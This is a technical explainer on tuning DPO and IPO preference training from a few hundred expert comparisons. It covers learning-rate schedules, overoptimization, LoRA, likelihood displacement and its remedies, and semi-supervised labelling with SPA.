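Multiplying every gradient by 5 multiplies Adam's m by 5 and v by 25, so the step stays the same. Steps shrink when gradients get smaller during a run, because v still reflects the earlier, larger ones. A larger β therefore doesn't make the early steps much larger, but it still makes steps shrink sooner.

If margins stay below 5, raising β from 0.01 to 0.1 only lowers the final gradient from 98% to 76% of its starting strength, whereas raising the learning rate tenfold makes every step ten times as large. Using a version of Adam, Feng and Yang got paraphrase accuracies between 89.69% and 89.75% at β values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, though they had far more than a few hundred examples.

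The absolute strength of the DPO gradient still matters when the loss has a second term. With an SFT term of weight α, the initial gradient on the preferred answer's log probability is β/2 from DPO and α from SFT. At β = 0.1, the two are equal when α = 0.05. Raising β to 0.5 with the same α makes the DPO gradient five times as large as the SFT gradient, so a team that changes β should also reconsider α.

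IPO doesn't have this reversal, because a larger τ both shrinks the initial gradient (the derivative at h = 0 is −1/τ) and sets a smaller target margin. Here too, Adam cancels most of the difference in initial gradient size. If margins reach only 3 by the end of a run, the gradient has fallen to 40% of its initial size at τ = 0.1 (a target of 5) and to 94% at τ = 0.01 (a target of 50).

### What fits into 28 updates

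With 300 pairs and a batch size of 32, three epochs (full passes through the data) take about 28 updates. Published recipes usually assume much longer runs. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained for about 2,031 updates on one dataset and 469 on another. The LoRA runs in *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) lasted 700 updates.

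Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every update, so the sum of the learning rates over a run is a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move. Developers usually raise the rate from near zero during a warm-up period, while Adam's averages are still unreliable, and many lower it again afterwards. In a short run, this schedule can matter as much as the peak rate.

| Schedule over 28 updates | Equivalent number of full-rate updates |
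|---|---|
| Constant rate | 28 |
| Warm-up over 20 updates, then constant | 18.5 |
| Warm-up over 3 updates, then linear decay to zero | about 14 |
| First 28 updates of a 150-update warm-up | 2.7 |

The last row shows why copying settings from a large experiment is risky. A team that kept a 150-update warm-up would get about a tenth of the intended movement and might conclude that the model had learned nothing from its labels. Even the 20 warm-up updates that *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses for runs of 52 and 104 updates would take up most of a 28-update run, where two or three are a better choice.

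The number of updates also depends on the batch size. Halving it to 16 gives 56 updates from the same three epochs, while a batch size of 256, which Guan and colleagues used, gives three or four.

Short runs may need higher learning rates. On a dataset where training took 469 updates, Mahadik and colleagues found that all five sizes of Qwen3 got their best overall results at 4 × 10⁻⁶, the highest rate in the shared grid. On another dataset, where training took 2,031 updates, the three largest models did best at 1 or 2 × 10⁻⁶. The datasets also differed in content, so the length of the run may not be the cause. For the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the best of nine settings on each dataset was the worst on the other.

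With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best combination of learning rate and β would beat the worst in an estimated 84.5% of comparisons, and the worst combinations left the model worse than it was after SFT.

*Olmo 3* (2025) tuned only the learning rate and the number of pairs, and kept β at 5. That value isn't comparable with the usual 0.1 because its loss divides each log ratio by the answer's length. For a 200-token answer, it is equivalent to a β of 0.025 without that division.

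### Quality rises and then falls

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, gave the standard account of what happens when training goes too far. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC at seven values of β. Each run made one pass through 92,000 pairs. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries of 256 new posts with human-written ones.

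With all three objectives, the win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. Most runs with a weak KL constraint did best within the first quarter of the epoch and then got worse, while KL kept growing. At a batch size of 128, a quarter of the epoch is about 180 updates, of which the first 150 were warm-up.

The learning rates of those 180 updates add up to about the same total as 105 updates at the full rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. A run of 28 updates at a constant 2 × 10⁻⁶ has about the same total. The comparison is rough, because successive updates partly cancel each other and the two setups differ in other ways, but it suggests that even a very short run can go past its peak performance.

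The 1-billion-parameter model overoptimized almost immediately, and larger models held up better. IPO was less prone to the problem than the other two objectives and reached lower KL at the same β. With IPO, the largest model showed little or no decline. (In this study, the IPO loss is (βh − 1)², so a β of 0.1 corresponds to a τ of 0.05.)

The win rates fitted a curve from earlier work on reward models,

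$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}},$$

where a and b are constants. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at log d = a/b − 1. At k times that distance, the curve has k(1 − log k) times its peak height. A quadratic in d, which fitted about equally well, has 2k − k² times its peak height. If R stands for the gain over the starting model, both curves show what it costs to stop at the wrong point.

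| KL compared with the best value | Gain kept, fitted curve | Gain kept, quadratic |
|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 85% | 75% |
| Half | 95% | 91% |
| Best value | 100% | 100% |
| Double | 92% | 83% |
| Four times | 61% | 0% |

Stopping too early therefore does less harm than stopping too late, by the same factor. A team unsure which of two checkpoints is better should take the one with the lower KL.

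Regularization can also be too strong. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that the implicit reward depended more on answer length in small models and under tight KL budgets. They suggest that a model with little capacity or a tight KL budget relies more on simple features. In the pharmacist example, a very tight budget could produce a model that has learned to write longer answers but not to name the dangerous interaction.

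Later work confirms the decline but doesn't establish a fixed time for it. *Olmo 3* reports that the best point depends on the task, and *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* suggests there may be an optimal number of samples. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, reduced the decline by multiplying the loss by a capped ratio that accounts for the reference model's distribution. Their method helped most when regularization was weak.

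Feng and Yang's sonnet runs are the closest test on a small set. With a batch size of 8, training on 97 pairs gave the best score after about 24 updates, and training on 65 pairs after about 33. With 325 pairs, the first epoch alone took about 41 updates, so the model may have been overtrained by the end of it, though noise could explain all these differences. Saving checkpoints every few updates, not just at the end of each epoch, would reveal a peak within the first epoch.

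### How much restraint LoRA adds

LoRA leaves the original weights fixed, which may limit how far the policy moves from the reference model, but it doesn't reliably keep the policy within a small KL budget. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) cites evidence that, in instruction tuning, LoRA shifts token probabilities less than full fine-tuning does. *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization* (2023) reports that a KL penalty wasn't critical in RLHF with LoRA, and conjectures that freezing most parameters already discourages large deviations. But the best win rates in that study came at a KL of 0.05 to 0.12 nats per token, or 5 to 12 nats for a 100-token answer, which is well above the 2 or so that 300 comparisons might support.

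LoRA appears to forget less than full fine-tuning partly because of how learning rates are chosen. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) compares the two methods on GPT-2 at many learning rates. When each method used the rate at which it learned best, LoRA learned less and forgot less. But full fine-tuning also learned less and forgot less when its rate was lowered, and there was always a fully fine-tuned checkpoint that learned more and forgot less than LoRA.

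Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times that for full fine-tuning. For runs of under about 100 updates, it suggests a factor of about 15, though only on anecdotal evidence. TRL's recommended settings for DPO have a similar ratio, with a default of 10⁻⁶ for full fine-tuning and about 10⁻⁵ for adapters such as LoRA.

The starting values of LoRA's two matrices, A and B, help explain why short runs need a higher learning rate. B starts at zero, so changes to A have no effect on the model until B has grown. In a layer 4,096 units wide, the entries of A start at a scale of about 0.016. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, changing them by that much would take about 1,600 updates, so a 28-update run trains almost nothing but B.

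Rank has little effect in a run this short. The usual implementation divides BA by the rank r, so the change to the layer is an average of r terms. At the first update, each term has the same expected size, so the expected change is the same at every rank. Thinking Machines found the early learning curves at different ranks so similar that they suspected a bug. Lowering the rank from 16 to 4 saves memory but is unlikely to make a short run change the model less.

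The evidence on whether LoRA or full fine-tuning learns more from a few hundred pairs is indirect. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning in SFT on small and medium datasets, as long as it covered all layers and the batches weren't too large, but they didn't test DPO. Feng and Yang found that full fine-tuning did better on paraphrase detection, reaching 89.24% accuracy after three epochs, compared with 86.34% for the best LoRA run. Their LoRA learning rate was only four times the full fine-tuning rate, which may explain some of the gap. Their training set was also very large.

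LoRA is still a convenient default because its checkpoints are small enough to save dozens of them, but its learning rate needs careful tuning. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* cites evidence that LoRA is more sensitive to the learning rate than full fine-tuning is, although Thinking Machines found that LoRA had a wider range of good rates in reinforcement learning.

### Changing β or the reference model during training

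Some methods adjust the regularization during training. β-DPO changes β from batch to batch, raising it when the implicit reward margins are large. TR-DPO instead updates the reference model, either by replacing it with the current policy at fixed intervals or by gradually blending in the policy's weights. Replacing the reference model resets every margin to zero, so gradients that had faded grow again. With each replacement, the policy can drift further from the original model.

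Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed ε-DPO, which chooses a β for each pair. The small constant ε here has nothing to do with label smoothing. At each update, the method does the following:

1. Take two values near the current β, a lower one, β/(1 + ε), and a higher one, β/(1 − ε).
2. Estimate the policy that training at each value would have produced. For the lower β, exaggerate the difference between the policy's and the reference model's raw token scores by a factor of 1 + ε. For the higher β, shrink it by a factor of 1 − ε.
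3. Compare how strongly the three policies favour the preferred answer over the rejected one.
4. If that preference weakens steadily as β rises, use the lower β for this pair. If it strengthens steadily, use the higher one. Otherwise keep the current β.
5. Update the policy, then make the average of the chosen values the new β.

DPO already computes the token scores of both models, so the estimates need no extra passes through either. The table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on UltraFeedback. The β-DPO and TR-DPO results come from those methods' own papers.

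| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.3% | 37.9% | 32.6% |
| β-DPO | 43.4% | 38.2% | n/a |
| TR-DPO, replacing | 42.8% | 47.2% | 32.4% |
| TR-DPO, blending | 43.5% | 46.8% | 34.7% |
| ε-DPO | 46.4% | 44.9% | 36.7% |

In a separate test on a 2-billion-parameter model, TR-DPO moved further from the original model than DPO or ε-DPO did, and it didn't match ε-DPO's quality at the same KL.

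ε-DPO tends to raise β for pairs with small margins, the reverse of what β-DPO does. When β differs between pairs in the same batch, Adam can't cancel the difference, so the pairs the model finds confusing get more influence. As with other methods that favour such pairs, this also gives more influence to labelling errors.

Neither method is much use in a run of 28 updates. With ε at 0.01, the shared β could change by a factor of at most about 1.3 over the whole run. Lee, Han and colleagues found that larger values of ε tended to hurt early in training, possibly because the policy was still too far from its optimum for the estimates to work. A 28-update run may never get past that stage. TR-DPO weakens the anchor to the original model, which is most needed when the dataset is small, and TRL's version doesn't work with LoRA.

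### What to watch while training

The loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to the quality of a DPO model, even though it is the obvious signal for early stopping. Mahadik and colleagues scored each setting from 0 (the best in the grid) to 1 (the worst). Choosing the setting with the lowest loss on 1,300 held-out pairs gave an average score of 0.53. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst in the grid on chat benchmarks.

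Part of the problem is that the loss depends on β. A margin of 5 gives a loss of 0.67 at β = 0.01 and 0.08 at β = 0.5, even if the two policies write identical answers. But even among runs with the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and overall quality ranged from −0.67 to 0.67 across the five model sizes.

Accuracy on the pairs, meaning the share that the implicit reward ranks correctly, isn't reliable either. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no clear relationship between accuracy and win rate within any model size. In experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, accuracy worked well for the two smallest models and poorly for the three larger ones.

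KL divergence is more useful for a small set of comparisons because measuring it takes no labels. The team samples an answer from the policy for each of a few hundred ordinary prompts and averages log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x). If this difference has a standard deviation of 3 nats across answers, 200 prompts give a standard error of about 0.2 nats. A low KL shows only that the policy is still close to the reference model, so someone still has to read the answers to judge whether they have improved.

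Early results can also mislead. Mahadik and colleagues found that the ranking of settings about 30% of the way through training usually resembled the final ranking, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.90 on their main dataset. But on the other dataset, one model's correlation fell to 0.08 at update 96 and was back at 0.72 by update 144. A single bad checkpoint is therefore not enough reason to abandon a run, especially when finishing it takes only minutes.

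### A procedure for a few hundred pairs

With so few labels, the expert's time is better spent judging the trained model's answers than supplying a large validation set for tuning. The numbers below are starting points for LoRA on about 300 pairs, and no experiment has tested this exact recipe.

1. Set β or τ to 0.1 and leave it there. Use LoRA on all layers with a rank of 8 or 16, a batch size of 16 or 32, and two or three warm-up updates followed by a constant learning rate.
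2. Train at three learning rates, such as 10⁻⁵, 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, for three epochs each. Save a checkpoint every four or five updates.
3. Measure the KL and average answer length of every checkpoint on about 200 unlabelled prompts. Discard checkpoints well above the KL that the number of comparisons can support (about 2 nats for 300 pairs, on the assumptions used earlier), and any whose answers have become repetitive or much longer or shorter.
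4. If no checkpoint has moved by even half a nat, raise the learning rate or train for longer. If the first checkpoint is already over the limit, lower the rate.
5. Pick two or three of the remaining checkpoints at different KL levels. Have the expert compare their answers with the starting model's on 20 to 30 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote which. So few verdicts can reveal only large differences, so choose the checkpoint with the lowest KL unless another is clearly better.
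6. Repeat the chosen run with two other random seeds, stopping after the same number of updates. If the KL or the answers differ greatly between seeds, lower the learning rate before trying a different β.

None of these steps should use the pairs reserved for the final test. If the expert prefers the starting model to every checkpoint, including those that differ only slightly from it, the problem is more likely to be the labels or the choice of pairs than β.

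## When training makes the preferred answers less likely

If the expert prefers the starting model to every checkpoint, training may have made the answers the expert chose less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log probability of the preferred answers falls even as the training loss goes down.

DPO and IPO can both make preferred answers less likely because their losses depend only on the margin between the preferred and rejected answers, which grows whenever the rejected answer's probability falls faster than the preferred one's. The probability lost by these two answers has to go to answers nobody compared. Razin and colleagues call this displacement benign if those answers are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

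### A three-answer example

Suppose a model can reply only "No", "Never" or "Yes", and an expert prefers "No" to "Never". The table below starts from invented probabilities, and its last two columns show two possible results of training.

| | Before training | Intended result | Displaced result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" (preferred) | 60% | 89.7% | 33.0% |
| "Never" (rejected) | 30% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
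| "Yes" (not compared) | 10% | 10.0% | 66.9% |
| Margin h | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| DPO loss at β = 0.1 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| IPO loss at τ = 0.1 | 25 | 0 | 0 |

Both results have a margin of 5, so they have the same loss under either objective, even though "Yes" has become the most common reply in one of them.

The displaced result can arise from how a language model computes probabilities. Before each token, the model converts the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding. Every token in the vocabulary also has its own list, called its unembedding. A token's raw score is the inner product of the two lists, which means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training on the pair moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the unembedding of "No" minus that of "Never".

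Suppose the unembeddings are (−1, 1) for "No", (−1, −1) for "Never" and (1, 2) for "Yes", where the first number separates disagreement from agreement. "No" and "Never" have the same first number, so their difference is (0, 2). Adding this difference to the hidden state raises the score of "No" by 2, lowers that of "Never" by 2 and raises that of "Yes" by 4. The score of "Yes" rises most because its second number is the largest, even though the pair contains no information about whether to agree.

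"No" gains probability at first, reaching 69% at a margin of 1, because "Never" is losing it quickly. Once "Never" has little probability left, "No" loses probability to "Yes".

Real models have the same geometry in many more dimensions. In Gemma-2B, the difference between the unembeddings of "No" and "Never" has a component of length 0.16 along the "No" unembedding and a component of length 3.14 perpendicular to it.

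### Training on a single prompt

Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked whether the model would make a given statement. After a short round of SFT, they ran 100 DPO updates on one prompt with a pair of one-token replies. They repeated this with ten prompts for each pair and discarded runs in which the loss was unstable.

| Model | Preferred and rejected replies | Largest fall in the preferred reply | Replies with a different meaning that rose |
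|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 85% to 1% | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 65% to 44% | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 98% to 39% | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 99% to 3% | none |

In the last row, the probability went to other spellings of the preferred reply, such as lowercase "yes". The effect also appeared in models that had skipped SFT. One pair was enough to cause it in an 8-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't require a large dataset or a small model.

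Some of the harmful shifts were brief. In OLMo, the probability of "Yes" had risen by 40 percentage points on average after five updates, but by update 25 nearly all the probability had moved to "no" and "No" with a leading space, which mean the same as the preferred reply. A run of only a few dozen updates could end during one of these shifts.

IPO had much the same effect. With OLMo, "No" fell from 88% to 1% at its lowest, and "Yes" had risen by 50 percentage points by update 25.

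### Refusal training that reduced refusals

The main experiment by Razin and colleagues used about as many pairs as a small specialist set. They took 450 unsafe requests from SORRY-Bench, a test of whether models refuse, removed 15, and used 85% of the rest for training, or about 370 pairs. Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each generated two answers to every request. A judge model marked each answer as a refusal or not, and if only one was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the preferred answer.

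One pass of DPO in batches of 32, or about 12 updates, made both models less safe. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on the test prompts. For example, Llama had twice refused to write an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme, but it wrote the email after DPO.

The models already refused most requests, so more than 70% of the pairs contained two refusals. As with "No" and "Never", the two answers differed only in how they refused. Training only on these pairs reduced refusals about as much as training on the full set, and so did training only on pairs of two non-refusals.

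The pharmacist's comparisons could have the same effect. If both answers name the dangerous drug combination and the pharmacist picks the better-worded one, training could make the warning less common. How often this happens in specialist fields is unknown. The refusal experiment probably shows a severe case, because Razin and colleagues chose the highest of five learning rates at which training stayed stable.

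### A score for similar pairs

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues propose the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let u_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts each token of the preferred answer, and u_l the same sum for the rejected answer. The score is

$$\mathrm{CHES} = \langle u_w, u_l\rangle - \lVert u_w\rVert^2,$$

where the first term is the inner product of the two sums and the second is the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. A higher score means that the model represents the answers as more similar, and it predicts a larger fall in the preferred answer.

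The formula simplifies a result about how the preferred answer's log probability changes at each moment of training. Inner products between tokens of the two answers mostly lower it, while those between tokens of the preferred answer mostly raise it. Each product is multiplied by its own coefficient, which is between −2 and 2. Razin and colleagues set all the coefficients to 1 because, on average, over 69% of them were positive in the models and datasets they checked.

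The raw score depends on length because nearly all the inner products are positive in current models, so a long rejected answer adds many positive terms. A length-normalized version uses averages instead of sums. If the preferred answer's average embedding is (2, 1), a rejected answer with an average of (2, 0) gives a score of 4 − 5 = −1, and one with an average of (−1, 2) gives 0 − 5 = −5. The second pair is safer to train on because its score is lower.

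To test the raw score, Razin and colleagues trained three models on subsets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, taken from five points between the lowest and highest scores. The likelihood of the preferred answers fell more as the subset's score increased, and it rose in the lowest-scoring subsets. Neither edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other) nor a comparison of the answers' final hidden embeddings alone predicted displacement.

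Length may explain part of this success. The rejected answer was often longer in the highest-scoring pairs, and the preferred answer was often longer in the lowest-scoring pairs. The test measured only the probability of the preferred answers, so it doesn't show that training on low-scoring pairs produces a better model.

### Filtering, an SFT term or more distinct answers

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies on the refusal task. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, added an SFT term to the loss, or replaced the pairs with more distinct ones. Each new pair combined a refusal with a non-refusal, both written by other models and labelled by humans. The table gives the average change in the preferred answers' log probability, in nats.

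| Training | Gemma, DPO | Llama, DPO | Gemma, IPO | Llama, IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | −73.4 | −65.9 |
| All pairs, with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | +10.1 | +20.3 |
| More distinct pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | +27.4 | +26.2 |
| Filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | −45.9 | −29.2 |

With DPO, all three remedies prevented the drop in refusals, and filtering raised the refusal rate more than the SFT term did. The preferred answers still became much less likely in the filtered runs, so the probability they lost must have gone largely to other refusals. A fall in the preferred answers' log probability is therefore not proof of harm.

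The filtered set contained only about 18 pairs. Keeping up to 15% of the data, or about 55 pairs, worked equally well, but the refusal rate fell again when more was kept. One pass over 18 pairs in batches of 32 is a single update, so the shorter run, rather than the filtering, may have prevented some of the damage. Refusal is also close to a single rule, which the models already followed most of the time. Deleting 95% of an expert's labels is hard to justify when the pairs teach many different distinctions.

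Adding an SFT term keeps all the labels, but the term needs a suitable weight. Razin and colleagues used 0.1 for Llama and 1 for Gemma with DPO, and 1,000 for both models with IPO. IPO needs a larger weight because its gradient is larger: at the start of training, the gradient on the margin was 100 for IPO (at τ = 0.01) and 0.05 for DPO (at β = 0.1). At τ = 0.1, IPO's initial gradient would be 10, so the equivalent weight would be about 100.

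Pairs whose two answers differ more are the most attractive option for a team that is still labelling. Their effect is harder to isolate, because the runs that tested them also used a fifth of the learning rate and answers from other models. But a team can get such pairs from its own model by sampling more answers per prompt. If 74% of answers are refusals and the samples are independent, two samples will include both a refusal and a non-refusal 38% of the time, and four samples will 70% of the time. The real figures will be lower because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. The expert should then compare an acceptable answer with an unacceptable one wherever possible.

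A result from Pan and colleagues suggests how little the team loses by avoiding pairs that agree on the main point. If π_w and π_l are the distributions of the preferred and rejected answers, the policy that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

An answer equally common among preferred and rejected answers has a ratio of 1, so the data give no reason to change its probability relative to other such answers.

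### When the remedies cost more than they save

Displacement is often harmless. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved many models at general instruction-following, where a prompt has many acceptable answers and the lost probability can go to any of them. Displacement is more likely to do harm in mathematics, where few answers are correct, and earlier studies found that DPO tends to lower scores on mathematics and reasoning tests. Questions about drug doses are closer to mathematics because they also have few correct answers.

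The remedies can do more harm than good on general instructions. Pang and colleagues tested several with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT model before DPO | 3.7% |
| DPO | 9.4% |
| DPO without the 10% of pairs with the highest CHES scores | 8.1% |
| DPO without the 50% with the highest CHES scores | 6.2% |
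| Cal-DPO | 4.6% |
| DPOP | 4.5% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 4.3% |

Cal-DPO calibrates the implicit rewards so that the preferred answer's reward does not decline. DPOP subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the preferred answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$h_{\mathrm{DPOP}} = h - \lambda\max\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}\right).$$

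If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 10 nats and that of the rejected one by 15, h is 5. With λ = 1, DPOP reduces this to −5, and training then pushes the preferred answer's probability back up strongly.

More tuning might have improved some of these results. Dropping 10% of the pairs may have made no difference, since the standard error for DPO was 1.3 points. But the three changed losses eliminated most of DPO's gain. They are worth trying when the model's answers show harm, but the table is a reason not to add them by default.

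### Other explanations

Ren and Sutherland proposed in 2024 that displacement comes from a squeezing effect, in which lowering the rejected answer's probability moves probability mainly to tokens that are already likely. Razin and colleagues object that, in the simple model used to derive this effect, raising the preferred answer's probability cancels it. They prove that if the hidden embedding stays fixed and only the unembeddings change, training on a pair of one-token answers can't make the preferred answer less likely. The squeezing effect may still contribute in real models, where the hidden embeddings and unembeddings both change.

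In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the KL penalty. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective that applies this penalty only to the answers in the dataset. An answer in the dataset with probability π_ref under the reference model and t × π_ref under the policy adds π_ref × t log t to the penalty. This term is zero at t = 1 and reaches its minimum at t = 1/e (about 0.37), so making the answer less likely, down to that point, lowers the penalty. If at least one answer outside the dataset has a reward as high as those in it, the best policy under this objective cuts every answer in the dataset to about 37% of its original probability or less.

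This explains why the DPO loss doesn't prevent displacement, but not why displacement is worst for pairs of similar answers. Also, cutting a probability to 37% of its original value lowers its log-probability by only 1 nat, while the average drops in the refusal experiment were around 50 nats.

Pipano and colleagues' alternative, SquaredPO, replaces t log t with (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. The implicit reward becomes β(log t)/t, which drops steeply as an answer becomes less likely. To predict a label with 90% confidence at β = 0.1 by lowering only the rejected answer's log probability, DPO must lower it by 22 nats and SquaredPO by only 2.3. In tests on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, SquaredPO reduced displacement and performed about as well as DPO on standard benchmarks.

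Pairs can also affect each other. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), an update on one pair raised the probability of the preferred answer and of answers similar in meaning to it, and lowered the probability of the rejected answer. The study suggests that such spillover can cause displacement when a model trains on many pairs. This fits the theory of Razin and colleagues, in which additional pairs can make displacement worse, most obviously when the preferred answer to one prompt is the rejected answer to another. In a medical dataset, "see a specialist" could easily be preferred for one prompt and rejected for another.

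### Signs in the training logs

Most training software logs the average implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers separately, often as "chosen" and "rejected" rewards. Displacement is visible in the chosen reward but not in the margin between the two. Dividing a reward by β gives the change in log probability, so at β = 0.1 a chosen reward of −1 means a fall of 10 nats. That is severe for a ten-token answer but slight for a 500-token one, so it helps to divide by the answer's length too.

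| Chosen reward | Rejected reward | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Training is working as intended on these pairs |
| Stays level | Falls sharply | Nearly all of the margin comes from suppressing rejected answers |
| Falls | Falls faster | Displacement |

Displacement may not appear immediately. In *ACPO* (2026), which studied models that process images and text, the chosen reward under DPO rose briefly and then declined steadily. The three-answer example shows the same pattern.

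Training may do damage elsewhere even if the preferred answers stay about as likely as before. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 549 pairs about company filings, using LoRA and a length-normalized DPO loss with an SFT term. After training, the preferred answers were about as likely as before, but the rejected ones had fallen by 14.2 nats per token. This fall accounted for at least 96% of the margin between the two.

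Meanwhile, the model got much worse at sorting requests into five categories, a task the pairs did not cover. Its average accuracy across eight seeds fell from 93.8% to 63.6%, partly because it invented category names. The pairs also didn't cover extracting details from filings, but accuracy on that task fell only from 97.5% to 97.0%. Yuan ran no comparison without the SFT term, so the cause of the damage is unclear. Sorting accuracy had already dropped 8.6 points after 20 updates, so a quick test of other tasks at that point could have revealed the problem.

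The logs don't show which answers gained the lost probability, so someone has to read new samples. One check is to rank the training pairs by how far the preferred answer's probability fell per token, take the 20 prompts with the largest falls, and sample several answers to each from the starting model and the trained one. The expert can then count how many of each model's answers have the quality that matters, such as a warning about the drug combination. If the counts are about the same, the displacement is probably harmless and needs no remedy.

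If the count drops, the team should first remove the pairs in which both answers have that quality or both lack it, then retrain. CHES scores can help find these pairs. Pang and colleagues took 50 minutes to score 60,000 pairs on eight H100 processors. At that rate, 300 pairs would take about 15 seconds. If removing pairs would leave too few, the team can instead keep them all and add an SFT term, starting with a small weight and repeating the count after each run.

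## Stretching a small set with generated or borrowed labels

Removing pairs of similar answers can leave a team with too few to train on. Replacing them takes expert time, whereas a program can label thousands of pairs overnight. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) estimate that an expert comparison takes 5 to 10 minutes and can cost $10 to $30.

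The usual method is to train a model on the expert's labels, known as the seed set, and have it write new answers to unlabelled prompts. A program labels the new pairs, and the team drops or down-weights doubtful labels before training again. If the program learned about the expert only from the seed set, its labels add no information about what the expert wants, but they can still help by applying what it learned to many more prompts.

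### Letting the policy label its own answers

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Spread Preference Annotation*, use the policy itself as the labeller. Their method, SPA, first runs DPO on the seed set, starting from an SFT model. Each later round has five steps:

1. Take a batch of new prompts and sample two answers to each from the latest policy.
2. Compute both answers' implicit rewards, with the original SFT model as the reference, and label the answer with the higher reward as preferred.
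3. Start a DPO run from the latest policy, with a frozen copy of that policy as the new reference model.
4. During the run, find the 10% of pairs with the least confident labels and apply label smoothing to them, with ε = 0.1.
5. Pass the resulting policy on to the next round.

Suppose the SFT model gives two answers log probabilities of −214 and −191, and the policy trained on the seed set gives them −210 and −190. At β = 0.1 the implicit rewards are 0.4 and 0.1, so the first answer gets the preferred label. The second answer is far more probable under both models, but training on the seed set raised the first one's log probability more. When Kim and colleagues dropped the reference model and labelled by raw probability, a round of training produced a clearly weaker model.

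The confidence in step 4 is σ(βh), the probability that the DPO loss assigns to the label. Every pair starts the round with a confidence of 0.5, so smoothing begins only after the first fifth of the run. The policy's preferences also tend to match labels that came from its previous version. To get a more independent check, Kim and colleagues compute the confidence from an extrapolated model that exaggerates the changes made by training, as ε-DPO does.

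With 2,000 seed labels and three rounds, this filtering raised the length-controlled win rate only from 14.4% to 15.4%, so most of the improvement came from the additional pairs.

### What 500 seed labels achieved

Kim and colleagues tested SPA on Mistral-7B with seed sets drawn from UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. The results below are win rates against GPT-4 on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2, after two rounds over 28,000 unlabelled prompts. The length-controlled rate estimates the win rate with the effect of answer length removed.

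| Seed labels | DPO, length-controlled | SPA, length-controlled | DPO, raw | SPA, raw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 7.58% | n/a | 4.72% | n/a |
| About 500 (0.8%) | 7.85% | 10.36% | 5.53% | 11.34% |
| About 1,000 (1.7%) | 7.68% | 12.36% | 5.49% | 13.72% |
| 2,000 (3.3%) | 9.03% | 16.23% | 7.68% | 19.94% |
| About 6,000 (10%) | 11.37% | 18.52% | 9.32% | 23.79% |

The standard errors are roughly 1 point, so plain DPO on 500 labels had no detectable effect. On the length-controlled rate, SPA with the same 500 labels did better than DPO on 2,000 labels and slightly worse than DPO on 6,000. SPA's advantage over DPO grew from 2.5 points with 500 labels to 7.2 points with 2,000, so it benefits from more labels and isn't a substitute for them.

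Plain DPO may have looked weak because it trained only briefly. Three passes through 500 pairs in batches of 32 take about 47 updates, at a low peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, while the two SPA rounds add 875 updates. But extra training alone doesn't explain the whole gain. Kim and colleagues ran the same kind of loop with 2,000 seed labels, using the SFT model, further trained on those labels, as a judge. That loop reached only 9.3%.

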